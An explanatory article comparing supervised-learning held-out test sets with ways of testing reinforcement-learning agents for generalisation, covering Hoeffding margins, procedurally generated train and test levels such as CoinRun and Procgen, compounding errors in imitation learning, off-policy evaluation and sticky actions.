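# Testing reinforcement-learning agents for generalisation and reasoning, compared with held-out test sets in supervised learning

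## What a held-out test set guarantees, and what reinforcement learning changes

Machine learning fits a computer model to data instead of having people write out its behaviour by hand. To check whether the fitting worked, researchers measure performance on a held-out test set, a collection of examples or tasks kept out of training and used only for this purpose. This has been standard practice since the late 1980s in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. Researchers in this field long tested agents on their training tasks, and benchmarks with separate training and test tasks began to spread only around 2018.

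Testing a supervised model and testing a reinforcement-learning agent raise the same question of what a score on tested cases lets us conclude about untested ones. Supervised learning has an exact answer, under conditions that are simple but easily violated. For agents, the answer depends on what counts as a case, and for many years the usual test contained only one case.

### The split and its guarantee

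In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, is an example. Each item is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image labelled with its digit. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images (Hardt and Recht, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, 2021).

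Suppose a team building a program to read digits fits a model to 50,000 of the training images and sets the other 10,000 aside as a validation set. It then tries larger and smaller networks, and faster and slower training, and keeps the version that makes the fewest mistakes on the validation images. Because the team chose that version by its validation score, the score is a little too high as an estimate of its accuracy on new images. So when every choice is final, the team runs the chosen model once on the 10,000 separate test images and reports the result.

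The training score would not serve this purpose. A program that merely stored its training images with their labels would label them all correctly, as the textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* points out, but it could only guess the label of a new image.

The guarantee attached to the test score comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Score each test item between 0 and 1 (here, 1 for a correct reading and 0 for a wrong one). Write μ for the true mean, the average score over everything the source of the images could produce, and m for the average over the n items in the test set. Suppose that the team fixed the model before the test, and that the items are i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed: every item is drawn separately from the same source. Then, for any margin t,

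$$P(|m-\mu| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Set the right-hand side equal to d, the risk of error one is willing to run, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − d,

$$|m-\mu| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/d)}{2n}}.$$

For n = 10,000 and d = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(40)/20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model reads 97% of the test digits correctly, the team can put its true accuracy between 95.6% and 98.4%, using a method that fails for at most one test set in twenty. With 100 test images, the margin would be 13.6 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many images.

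The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or the training data, so it holds for a network with a billion parameters as well as for a straight line. It is somewhat imprecise because it allows for the worst case, in which half the scores are zeros and half are ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best methods now read about 99.87% of MNIST correctly. That is 13 mistakes in 10,000, an error rate about a tenth of the 1.4-point margin. Statisticians have formulas that give tighter margins for scores this close to 100%.

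### The conditions

The test items must come from the source one wants to make a claim about. MNIST would have failed this requirement if it had kept the split in the original government data, where the training digits came from 2,000 employees of the US Census Bureau and the test digits from 500 high-school students. A team using that split would have learned, to within 1.4 points, how well its model reads students' handwriting, but not how well it reads anyone else's. MNIST's creators shuffled the two groups together before splitting them.

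The "same source" requirement is also stricter than it sounds. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks using the original procedure, every model they tested scored markedly lower on the new images. Hardt and Recht conclude that generalisation in this sense means doing well on more data from the same source, and "decidedly *not*" on data from other sources.

Independence is easier to overlook. In 1959 two engineers at Bell Labs, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, began collecting 26 capitals and 10 digits from each of 50 people, or 1,800 characters in all. In what may be the earliest train-test split, Woody Bledsoe trained a recogniser on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10. It got about 60% of the characters wrong. Ten writers supply 360 characters, and with n = 360 the formula gives a margin of 7 points. But one person's characters resemble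 each other, so the independent draws are the writers. With each writer's error rate as a single score, n is 10 and the margin is 43 points, which is hardly a guarantee. Bledsoe was still right to hold out whole writers. If he had put some of each person's characters on both sides of the split, the test would have measured how well the program reads the writers it was trained on.

The last condition is that nobody used the test set to choose the model. Testing several models does little harm if the team fixed all of them in advance. For 20 models, the margin that covers all of them at once is 1.8 points, compared with 1.4 for a single model. But if the team uses one result to design its next model, that model depends on the test items and the formula no longer applies. Repeating this gradually makes the test set a less reliable measure of performance on new data.

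Even when every condition is met, the guarantee covers the model's scores, not how the model produced them. Suppose all the sevens in both the training and test sets were on slightly darker paper. A model that recognised sevens by the paper would do very well on the test set, and its true mean score on data from that source would also be high. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. A larger test set from the same source would measure the mean score more precisely but would not reveal the shortcut.

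### What an agent does

A digit reader gives one answer per image, and its answer has no effect on the next image, whereas an agent's actions affect what it observes next. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) turned the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games into a test for agents. The agent receives an observation, here the picture on the screen, about fifteen times a second. It responds with an action, a combination of buttons to press, and then receives a reward, a number that is positive when Sonic moves right, towards the end of the level, and negative when he moves left. An episode is one run of a task from start to end. In this game it ends when Sonic finishes the level, loses a life or reaches 4,500 steps, roughly five minutes. The return is the total reward collected in an episode. Covering the whole level earns 9,000, with a bonus of up to 1,000 for finishing quickly.

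The rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has observed is its policy. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H\right],$$

where π is the policy, H is the number of steps in the episode, and the average runs over chance events in the game and in the policy's own choices. (Training algorithms often give later rewards less weight, but researchers generally report the plain sum.)

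The agent has to learn from rewards alone which button was right, and rewards can be misleading. At one point in Sonic's Labyrinth Zone, the only way forward is a long detour to the left. The player loses reward at every step of it, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get back to the earlier score. The agent's choices also determine which screens it sees next, so two agents on the same level may face quite different problems.

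### Testing on the training game

For most of the field's history, researchers trained an agent on a task and then reported its return on that same task. The best-known example is the Arcade Learning Environment, which offers dozens of Atari 2600 games. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) became well known as the first algorithm to reach human-level play in a large share of them. Researchers trained a separate agent for each game, commonly on 200 million frames (about 38 days of play), and reported its score in that game.

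This was reasonable if the goal was to solve the game. A backgammon program doesn't need to be tested on chess. According to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), classical reinforcement learning studied learning in one fixed environment, and "generalisation" meant coping with unfamiliar situations inside it. The Atari work had a broader aim for its learning algorithm, which was meant to be able to learn many games with one set of settings.

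Some Atari researchers held games out in a limited sense. In 2013 the Arcade Learning Environment's creators divided its games into a training group and a test group. They used the training group to choose the algorithm's settings, then trained new agents on each test game. This guards against tuning a method to particular games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommend the practice and complain that others followed it inconsistently. But the test games were new only to the people doing the tuning, because every agent still trained on the game it was scored on.

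Hoeffding's formula applies to such a score. If a frozen policy plays 10,000 independent episodes of one game, and the returns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their average is within 0.014 of the policy's true mean on that game. This measures skill at that game very precisely, but because all the episodes come from it, the average gives no information about transfer to another game, or even to another level.

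Another weakness of the early Atari environment was that it contained no randomness. Every game started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome, so an agent could do well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues demonstrate this with an algorithm named the Brute. It keeps a tree of every history it has been through, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. It cannot treat two similar screens alike. They ran it beside DQN on five games, then repeated the experiment with "sticky actions", where at each step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of the new one.

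| Average score | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders, but its scores collapsed on all five games under sticky actions. DQN's scores barely changed, which is good evidence that DQN had learned to respond to the screen.

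Randomness only partly prevents memorisation. The Sonic benchmark also has sticky actions, and Nichol and colleagues tested a script on it that ignores the screen and replays the button sequences that have scored highest. With a million steps of practice on each test level, the script averaged 1,904 points, while PPO, a standard learning algorithm, averaged 1,489. People averaged 7,438. An agent that can recover from a delayed button press on a familiar level may also still fail on an unfamiliar one. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Munos and Bengio (2018) found that standard agents overfit in various ways, and that their maze agents often memorised particular mazes despite sticky actions and random starting points.

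By then the complaint was widespread. Nichol and colleagues wrote that the field tends to "train on the test set". Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced the game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where they observed that agents that had mastered ten levels of a game often failed badly on the eleventh. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that existing methods also generalise poorly in continuous control, where an agent might move a robot's joints rather than press one of a few buttons.

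The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further than the usual practice in supervised learning. It recommends different distributions for training, validation and final testing, because an agent can overfit to map layouts, traffic patterns or even bugs in a simulator. For an agent that manages a communications network, that means holding out days of heavy load and link failures as well as random seeds. Hoeffding's formula still applies, since it never depended on where the training data came from. But the score now describes performance under the held-out conditions, and somebody has to argue that those are the conditions that matter.

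### Three claims about one agent

When a report says an agent succeeds, it can mean that the agent does well on what it trained on, that it does well on new instances of the same kind, or that it does well because it reasons. Each claim needs different evidence, as the example of a maze shows.

An agent that always gets out of the one maze it trained in may have stored a list of turns. Its score there supports only the claim about the training task. To show that the agent can handle new instances, the tester needs mazes that it never saw in training, drawn from the same generator. The supervised guarantee then carries over, with mazes in place of handwritten digits. Here n is the number of mazes, as it was the number of writers in Bledsoe's test, and running the agent many times through the same few mazes does not increase it.

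An agent that solves thousands of new mazes may be planning a route from what it has seen, or it may have learned to follow the right-hand wall, which leads to the goal in every maze without loops and requires no planning. If the generator makes only mazes without loops and the time limit is generous, both policies score 100%, and testing on more mazes from that generator will never distinguish them. A maze with its goal on an island of walls would distinguish them, because the planner would reach the goal while the wall-follower circled forever.

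## Separate training and test levels

The natural unit to hold out when testing an agent is the level, which is one concrete instance of a task, such as one maze layout. Holding out single screens would not work, because most screens in a game look almost the same as the ones just before and after them. An agent trained on the other screens would already have seen nearly everything in the test. The tester also cannot list the screens in advance, since the agent's actions determine which ones appear.

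### Task families and the generalisation gap

Kirk and colleagues treat all the levels of a game as one family of tasks, called a contextual Markov decision process. Each task has its own context, which can be a layout, a set of physical constants such as friction and gravity, or just a seed, the number that fixes all of a level generator's random choices. The context can change only between episodes. Depending on the family, it may affect where the agent starts, what it observes, how the world responds to its actions and what earns reward. Only the set of available actions is the same for every task. The description also fits problems outside games. The context is the patient for a program that plans medical treatment, and it includes the city, the weather and the destination for a self-driving car.

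A test of generalisation needs one set of contexts for training and another for testing. If J<sub>c</sub>(π) is the expected return of policy π in the task with context c, the generalisation gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_{\text{train}}}\left[J_c(\pi)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_{\text{test}}}\left[J_c(\pi)\right],$$

the average score on training levels minus the average score on unseen test levels.

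The gap between training and test scores can be misleading on its own. An agent that scores 9 in training and 6 in the test has the same gap as one that scores 4 and 1. An agent that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero, and a test set that happens to be easier than the training set makes any agent's gap smaller. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents first by their test score and using the gap as a supplement. When the test score is poor, a large gap means that the agent mastered its training levels without learning the game, while a small gap means that it did not master even the training levels.

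### First attempts: mazes and Sonic

The 2018 maze study by Zhang and colleagues already used separate training and test levels. Their agents moved through small grid mazes, collecting objects that gave reward and avoiding those that reduced it. Each maze was generated from a seed number, and the researchers kept one pool of seeds for training and another for testing. Many copies of the agent played the training mazes at once and sent updates to a shared network. One extra copy used the latest version of the network to play only test mazes and sent no updates. This let the researchers follow the test score throughout training without the agent learning from the test mazes.

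The researchers trained agents on sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes. The best agents always earned the maximum reward on their training mazes, but their test scores varied widely, and agents with only 10 training mazes did badly on even the easiest kind. In another experiment, they flipped the sign of each object's reward by a coin toss, separately for each training maze, so that no general rule could tell good objects from bad. Agents with small training sets still came close to the maximum reward, which they could do only by remembering individual mazes.

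The Sonic benchmark of Nichol and colleagues uses 58 levels made by human designers and holds out 11 for testing, chosen so that the test contains mostly familiar objects and textures in unfamiliar layouts. The agent can practise for a million steps on each test level, which makes the benchmark easier than a zero-shot test, in which the agent gets no further training on the test tasks. Training first on the other 47 levels raised PPO's average score from 1,489 to 3,128 points. But after about 50 million steps of that training, further improvement on the training levels no longer carried over to the test levels, and the zero-shot score barely rose after the first few million steps. It was hard to tell whether the algorithm or the small number of training levels was to blame.

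### CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues overcame the shortage by generating levels with a program. In CoinRun, the agent's character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right, avoiding fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin, so an agent's average return is proportional to the percentage of levels it solves. An episode ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

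The generator makes each level from a seed. It picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same level, and there are 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) seeds.

The researchers trained nine agents. Eight had fixed training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and played a random level from their set in each episode. The ninth had an unbounded set, with a new random seed for each episode, and played about two million different levels. All nine trained with PPO for 256 million steps, so the agent with 100 levels replayed each of them thousands of times. The researchers then stopped training and averaged each agent's score over 10,000 episodes, both on its training levels and on unseen levels. They ran the experiment five times with new training sets, and repeated it with a larger network.

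| Training levels | Small network: training | Test | Gap | Larger network: training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
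| Unbounded | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

After training on 100 levels, the small network solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new ones, a gap of 32.66 points. Training on 16,000 levels reduced the gap to 1.66 points. Only about two-thirds of that reduction came from better play on new levels, and the rest came from a ten-point fall in the training score. The larger network's training score hardly fell, so almost all of the reduction in its gap came from better play on new levels.

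Network size made no difference with 100 training levels. With 500, the larger network solved about ten percentage points more of the unseen levels than the small one, though it still had a gap of 18.91 points between training and unseen levels. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels as a standard setting for comparing remedies. Several methods from supervised learning narrowed the gap, including one that covers random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles during training. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these.

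### When more levels raise the training score

The same researchers built two other games, RandomMazes and CoinRun-Platforms, to check that CoinRun was not a special case. In RandomMazes the agent has 500 steps to find the goal in a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide, and it sees only the 9-by-9 patch around itself. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92.09% of those and 68.13% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, the scores were 99.19% and 87.49%, whereas the same number of levels in CoinRun had removed nearly all of the larger network's gap between training and test scores. In RandomMazes the gap vanished only at about 128,000 mazes. Agents in this game must remember where they have been, and the researchers suspect that their networks' form of memory generalises poorly.

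CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins across a larger level. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns 9 more. The researchers trained agents on it for two billion steps.

| Training levels | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 | 11.82 |
| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 | 6.42 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 | 1.45 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 | 0.33 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 | 0.09 |
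| Unbounded | 15.96 | 15.89 | 0.07 |

The test score rises all the way down the table, as expected. The training score falls at first and then rises above its starting point. In supervised learning, the training score usually only falls, because a larger training set is harder to fit.

Cobbe and colleagues explain the rise in training score by an implicit curriculum. Some generated levels are much easier than others, so an agent can learn to jump or avoid monsters on the easy ones and then use those skills on levels it would otherwise have failed. Learning each level separately works only when there are few of them. With many levels, skills that carry over from one training level to another raise the training score too. This explanation is an interpretation of the curve and was not tested in a separate experiment. The training budget also matters, since these agents had not finished learning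 after two billion steps. With unbounded levels, scores levelled off at about 20 points after roughly six billion steps. The table therefore partly shows how fast agents learn from different numbers of levels, as well as how well they can eventually play.

Training rewards an agent for memorising its levels. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) compare such an agent to a speedrunner, a player who has memorised a level and takes a running jump because they know the landing spot is safe. They prove that, on a finite set of levels, the highest-scoring policy may be one that identifies its level and then plays the best moves for it. A cautious policy that suits unknown levels can score lower in training.

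Their CoinRun results fit this account. A standard agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 out of 10 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones, while an agent trained on unbounded levels averaged 9.14 and 9.05. On training levels that both agents solved, the unbounded agent took 4.65 frames longer on average, in episodes of about 45 to 50 frames, though the difference varied a lot between levels.

Bertran and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected gap between the training score and the true mean over all levels. The limit falls as the number of training levels grows and as the policy carries less information about which levels it trained on. This information seems to matter in practice, since *DRED* (2024) finds that an estimate of it tracks the gap well in Procgen, a later set of games. Replaying the levels where the agent's predictions of its own future reward are least accurate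 reduces both the information and the gap, but it risks training the agent on a different mix of levels from the test mix.

### Procgen and its use today

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the CoinRun method to the 16 games of Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores, and in many of the games the training score again rose once levels were plentiful. The recommended test is harder. Agents train on 500 levels for 200 million steps, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps in an easier version, and are then tested zero-shot on the full range of levels.

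Researchers also trained agents in an arrangement that resembles Atari, in which levels always come in the same order and any failure ends the episode. The agents became competent on the first several levels. When the researchers randomised the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Researchers still use Procgen in 2026, usually the easier version. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 of each game and tests on levels from 200 onward. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) also uses 200 training levels, but it builds a world model from recorded play on them. A world model is a network that predicts how the game will respond to an action. The paper then tests agents on unseen levels.

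Agents can score well on their training levels in Procgen and still play new levels no better than chance. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with a policy that picks every action at random, on the same levels. In Heist, a game about collecting keys to open locks, agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on their training levels, where the random policy averaged 3.54. On unseen levels, the agents averaged 3.00 and the random policy 3.15. Heist gives a reward of 10 only for completing a level, so the trained agents completed about 30% of new levels and the random policy about 32%.

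One of the two network designs in the study had a gap of 4.47 on Heist and the other 3.41. Neither clearly beat random play on new levels, but without the random-play scores a reader might conclude from the smaller gap that the second design generalises better. After eight million steps, agents clearly beat random play on unseen levels in five of eight games. These agents had less training than is standard, but Keshari notes that the test score on the easier version of Heist also ended close to the random-play score in the original Procgen results.

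The gap between training and test performance is easier to close in simpler grid worlds. In MiniGrid, a collection of small grid tasks, about 1,000 training levels are enough, according to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), compared with more than 10,000 in the Procgen games it studied. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents on 1,000 grid layouts drawn evenly from all the valid ones, and its best method solves nearly all of them. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains each MiniGrid agent on a single level and scores it on 1,000 others. It does this to produce agents that generalise to very different degrees, including some that fail completely, so that a second program can learn to predict an agent's test score from its network.

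For agents built on language models, a whole website may be the equivalent of a level. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that held-out tasks ideally use different websites from the training tasks, since a new task on a familiar site is a weaker test.

### Validation levels

As with the digit reader, choosing an agent's network, learning rate or stopping point by its test score makes the final result too high. The test curve that Zhang and colleagues plotted is useful for studying how overfitting develops, but a developer who kept the agent from the curve's peak would be using the test levels to choose the agent. So would a developer who stopped training a Sonic agent at 50 million steps because its test score levels off there.

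The remedy is a third pool of levels, used for validation. A seeded generator can supply these with almost no extra effort. For example, a developer could train on seeds 0 to 199, compare versions on seeds 200 to 1,199, and keep seeds from 10,000 onward for a single test of the chosen version. Hand-made levels are harder to spare, since every validation level taken from Sonic's 58 leaves one fewer for training or testing.

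The agent should not train on the validation levels, though its scores on them may guide the training. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outer search repeatedly adjusts the reward that the agent trains on, using only the agent's total return on each validation level. The experiments used simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop. On test levels, the resulting agents did better than PPO agents trained on one fixed environment. Because the search selects for high validation scores, a separate test set is needed to measure how much of the improvement carries over to other levels.

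### What the generator leaves out

An agent with an unbounded training set has no gap between training and test performance to measure. In the last row of each table above, the agent met practically every training level for the first time, so the training and test columns measure the same thing and the small differences between them are noise. This is true even of agents that perform imperfectly, such as CoinRun's small network, which still failed on about one level in ten. Cobbe and colleagues warn that settings which speed up learning on unbounded levels do not always improve generalisation, and they prefer to measure generalisation with a fixed training set.

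Kirk and colleagues say that holding out a few seeds from an unlimited supply shows little except that the agent has not memorised its training levels. They still recommend it as the standard test throughout reinforcement learning, because it is better than testing on the training task. Training on generated tasks can produce more capable agents. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) reports that running more copies of the environment at once kept performance improving for much longer in Kinetix, a family of randomly generated physics puzzles.

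In all these tests, however, the "new" levels come from the same generator with new seeds. CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent that runs right and ignores the coin could do as well on unseen levels as one that looks for it. Moving the coin would reveal the difference. Similarly, an agent could solve unseen mazes in RandomMazes by following walls, because the generator never makes mazes with loops.

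Different seeds can produce the same level. This must happen often with the smallest RandomMazes, which have only nine cells. In its MiniGrid experiments, *Leveraging weights signals* added random noise to what the agent sees, to make sure that the test levels differed from the training levels.

Kirk and colleagues point out that if a generator accepts only a seed, the tester can vary only the number of training levels. A tester who can set the context directly, such as friction or gravity, can create more informative splits. Suppose an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and then with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 0.9 combines two familiar values in a new way. A test with friction at 0.2 goes outside the training range, which is usually harder. Kirk and colleagues recommend generators that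 let the researcher set the important factors and fill in the details at random.

Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) follow this approach for heating and cooling in *Building2Building*. They generated 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 of each of six types, and split them into a training set and a test set. One of their tests changes the climate and the building's construction but keeps the agent's task the same. Others change the target temperatures and the weight given to saving energy, the equipment the agent controls, or the type of building. A poor result on one test therefore points to the kind of change the agent cannot handle.

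*Vintix II* (2026) makes a similar split on one setting of a simulated industrial plant, called the setpoint. Its training tasks use setpoints from 0 to 75, and its held-out tasks use setpoints from 80 to 100. A good score on the held-out tasks is evidence that the agent copes with higher setpoints than it trained on, but not that it would cope with other changes.

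## Scoring an agent whose actions shape its own test

A tester who holds out a level fixes where the agent starts and how the level responds, but the agent's actions determine which situations it faces. A wrong turn at step 10 of a maze changes what the agent sees at step 11 and perhaps for the rest of the episode.

### How errors compound

Suppose a digit classifier makes mistakes on 1% of images and a game-playing agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps. On 100 images, the classifier makes one mistake on average and still gets the other 99 right. If every mistake the agent makes is fatal, like a step into a pit, its chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 is below 1%. To have a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps, it would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

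Not every error is fatal, and how much an ordinary error costs is a central question in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy the recorded actions of an expert such as a human driver. This is supervised learning, with observations as the inputs and the expert's actions as the labels, so a developer can compute an ordinary held-out score: how often the agent picks the expert's action on recorded observations that it did not train on. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how little this score guarantees. Let ε be the agent's error rate in the situations that the expert met, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If C is the expected total cost of an episode of T steps, then

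$$C(\text{agent}) \le C(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains intuitively why the number of wasted steps can grow with the square of the episode length. If an agent errs with probability ε at each step, the chance that its first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)<sup>t−1</sup>. An agent that is lost from then on wastes the remaining T − t + 1 steps of a T-step episode. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, such an agent wastes on average about 0.5 steps of a 100-step episode and about 2 steps of a 200-step episode, because doubling the length roughly doubles both the chance of getting lost and the time spent lost.

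The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the loss really does grow this fast. It grows more slowly where mistakes can be undone. If one wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε, provided that ε is now the error rate in the situations that the agent itself reaches. Ross and colleagues built a training method on this. The agent drives, the expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken, and the agent retrains on everything collected so far. They used it to steer a car in a racing game and to play *Super Mario Bros.*

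*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) narrowed the pessimistic result by studying training that penalises the agent for giving a low probability to the expert's action, instead of counting mismatches. If the expert never randomises, and the agent can represent the expert's policy and uses one rule at every step, the paper's bound grows only in proportion to T. If the total reward also has a fixed range, the bound does not grow with T at all. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beam Rider, longer episodes did not make the imitators worse relative to the expert. When the expert does randomise, growth with the square of T can still be unavoidable.

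Compounding error may also explain fewer of the failures of imitation-trained agents than is often assumed. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reports tasks where agents that choose an action at every step almost completely fail, while agents that commit to about two dozen actions at a time do well. Having fewer chances to go wrong can't be the full explanation, because an agent that chose every action separately, with random delays, also performed strongly.

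The held-out score on the expert's recordings still cannot replace running the agent. An agent that errs in 1% of the expert's situations may recover from each error or crash after the first, and the recordings contain neither outcome.

Episode length can also magnify a difference between training and test conditions. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) add up how far each of an agent's actions falls short of the best available one, and prove an upper limit on how much this total can differ between training and deployment. In this limit, a difference in starting conditions is multiplied by the episode length, and a difference in how the world responds to actions is multiplied by the square of that length. The limit describes the worst case, but it suggests a slightly inaccurate simulator is a bigger problem for a long task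 than for a short one.

### Why recorded episodes are not a test set

Sometimes a developer cannot run the agent to test it. For example, a hospital may have a new treatment policy but only have records of patients treated under the old one, and trying the new policy on patients just to score it would be dangerous. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from episodes that another policy produced. This is difficult because the records contain only the consequences of the old policy's actions, not what would have happened where the new policy would have acted differently.

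The standard correction, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. The weight of an episode is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that a policy takes the recorded action a<sub>t</sub> in the recorded situation s<sub>t</sub>. The evaluator multiplies each return by its weight and takes the average. This average is correct in expectation, as long as the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take.

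An estimate that is correct in expectation can still be far off when episodes are long. Suppose the old policy tossed a coin at each step to go left or right, and the new policy always goes right, which earns a return of exactly 1. A recorded episode of ten steps has weight 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 if it went right at every step, and weight 0 otherwise. With 1,000 recorded episodes, there is a 38% chance that none went right at every step, and the estimate is then 0. With one such episode the estimate is 1.02, and with two it is 2.05. If episodes had 20 steps, only about one in a million would go right at every step.

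Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that the mean squared error can grow like 2<sup>H</sup>, even when each reward is weighted only by the actions leading up to it. The effective episode is shorter when both policies are built from the same multi-step routines. If each routine lasts at least J steps, the worst-case exponent falls from H to H/J. In a simulated taxi task, three-step routines cut the error by about a factor of ten compared with single actions.

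Another approach fits a model of the environment to the records and runs the new policy inside the model. These estimates vary less, but errors in the model make them inaccurate, and the size of those errors is hard to judge from the data. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combine this approach with importance sampling. The model predicts the return, and importance weights correct the prediction wherever it differs from the records. The result is right on average, and it varies less than importance sampling if the model is good. When the environment is very random, the estimate can still vary a lot, even if the model predicts expected returns perfectly. The method also needs a held-out set of records that were not used to train the policy or fit the model.

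Such refinements do not remove the basic problem. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that two popular ones, including reward-by-reward weighting, do not always reduce variance. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that when there are very many possible situations, the exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions. Where a simulator exists, running the policy in it is far more reliable, so a held-out set for agents normally consists of playable levels rather than recordings.

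### Memorised action sequences

Running the agent live can still mislead if the game unfolds the same way every time, because an agent can then score well by memorising button presses. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which one such agent, the Brute, beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

One early remedy was to begin each episode with a random number of "do nothing" actions, up to 30. *Go-Explore*, an algorithm for games with rare rewards, was tested this way, and *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that with only 30 different starting states, memorising is harder but still possible. Machado and colleagues add that the idle steps have no effect in Freeway. Starting from random points in a human's game gives more varied situations, but everything after the start is still predictable, so methods like the Brute continue to do well.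 It also makes scores hard to compare, because an agent that starts near the end of a game of Pong cannot earn the 21 points available in a full game.

Sticky actions, which repeat the previous button press with a probability of 25%, disturb the whole episode. If every press in a script differs from the one before, the chance that 100 presses all take effect on time is 0.75<sup>100</sup>, about 3 in 10 trillion. Machado and colleagues preferred this to replacing the agent's action with a random one, which can be unfair to an agent that plays well. In Q*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, a single random hop off the edge loses a life. With sticky actions, an agent can prepare by choosing "do nothing" before it lands at the edge, so that the previous hop has probably stopped repeating by the time it lands.

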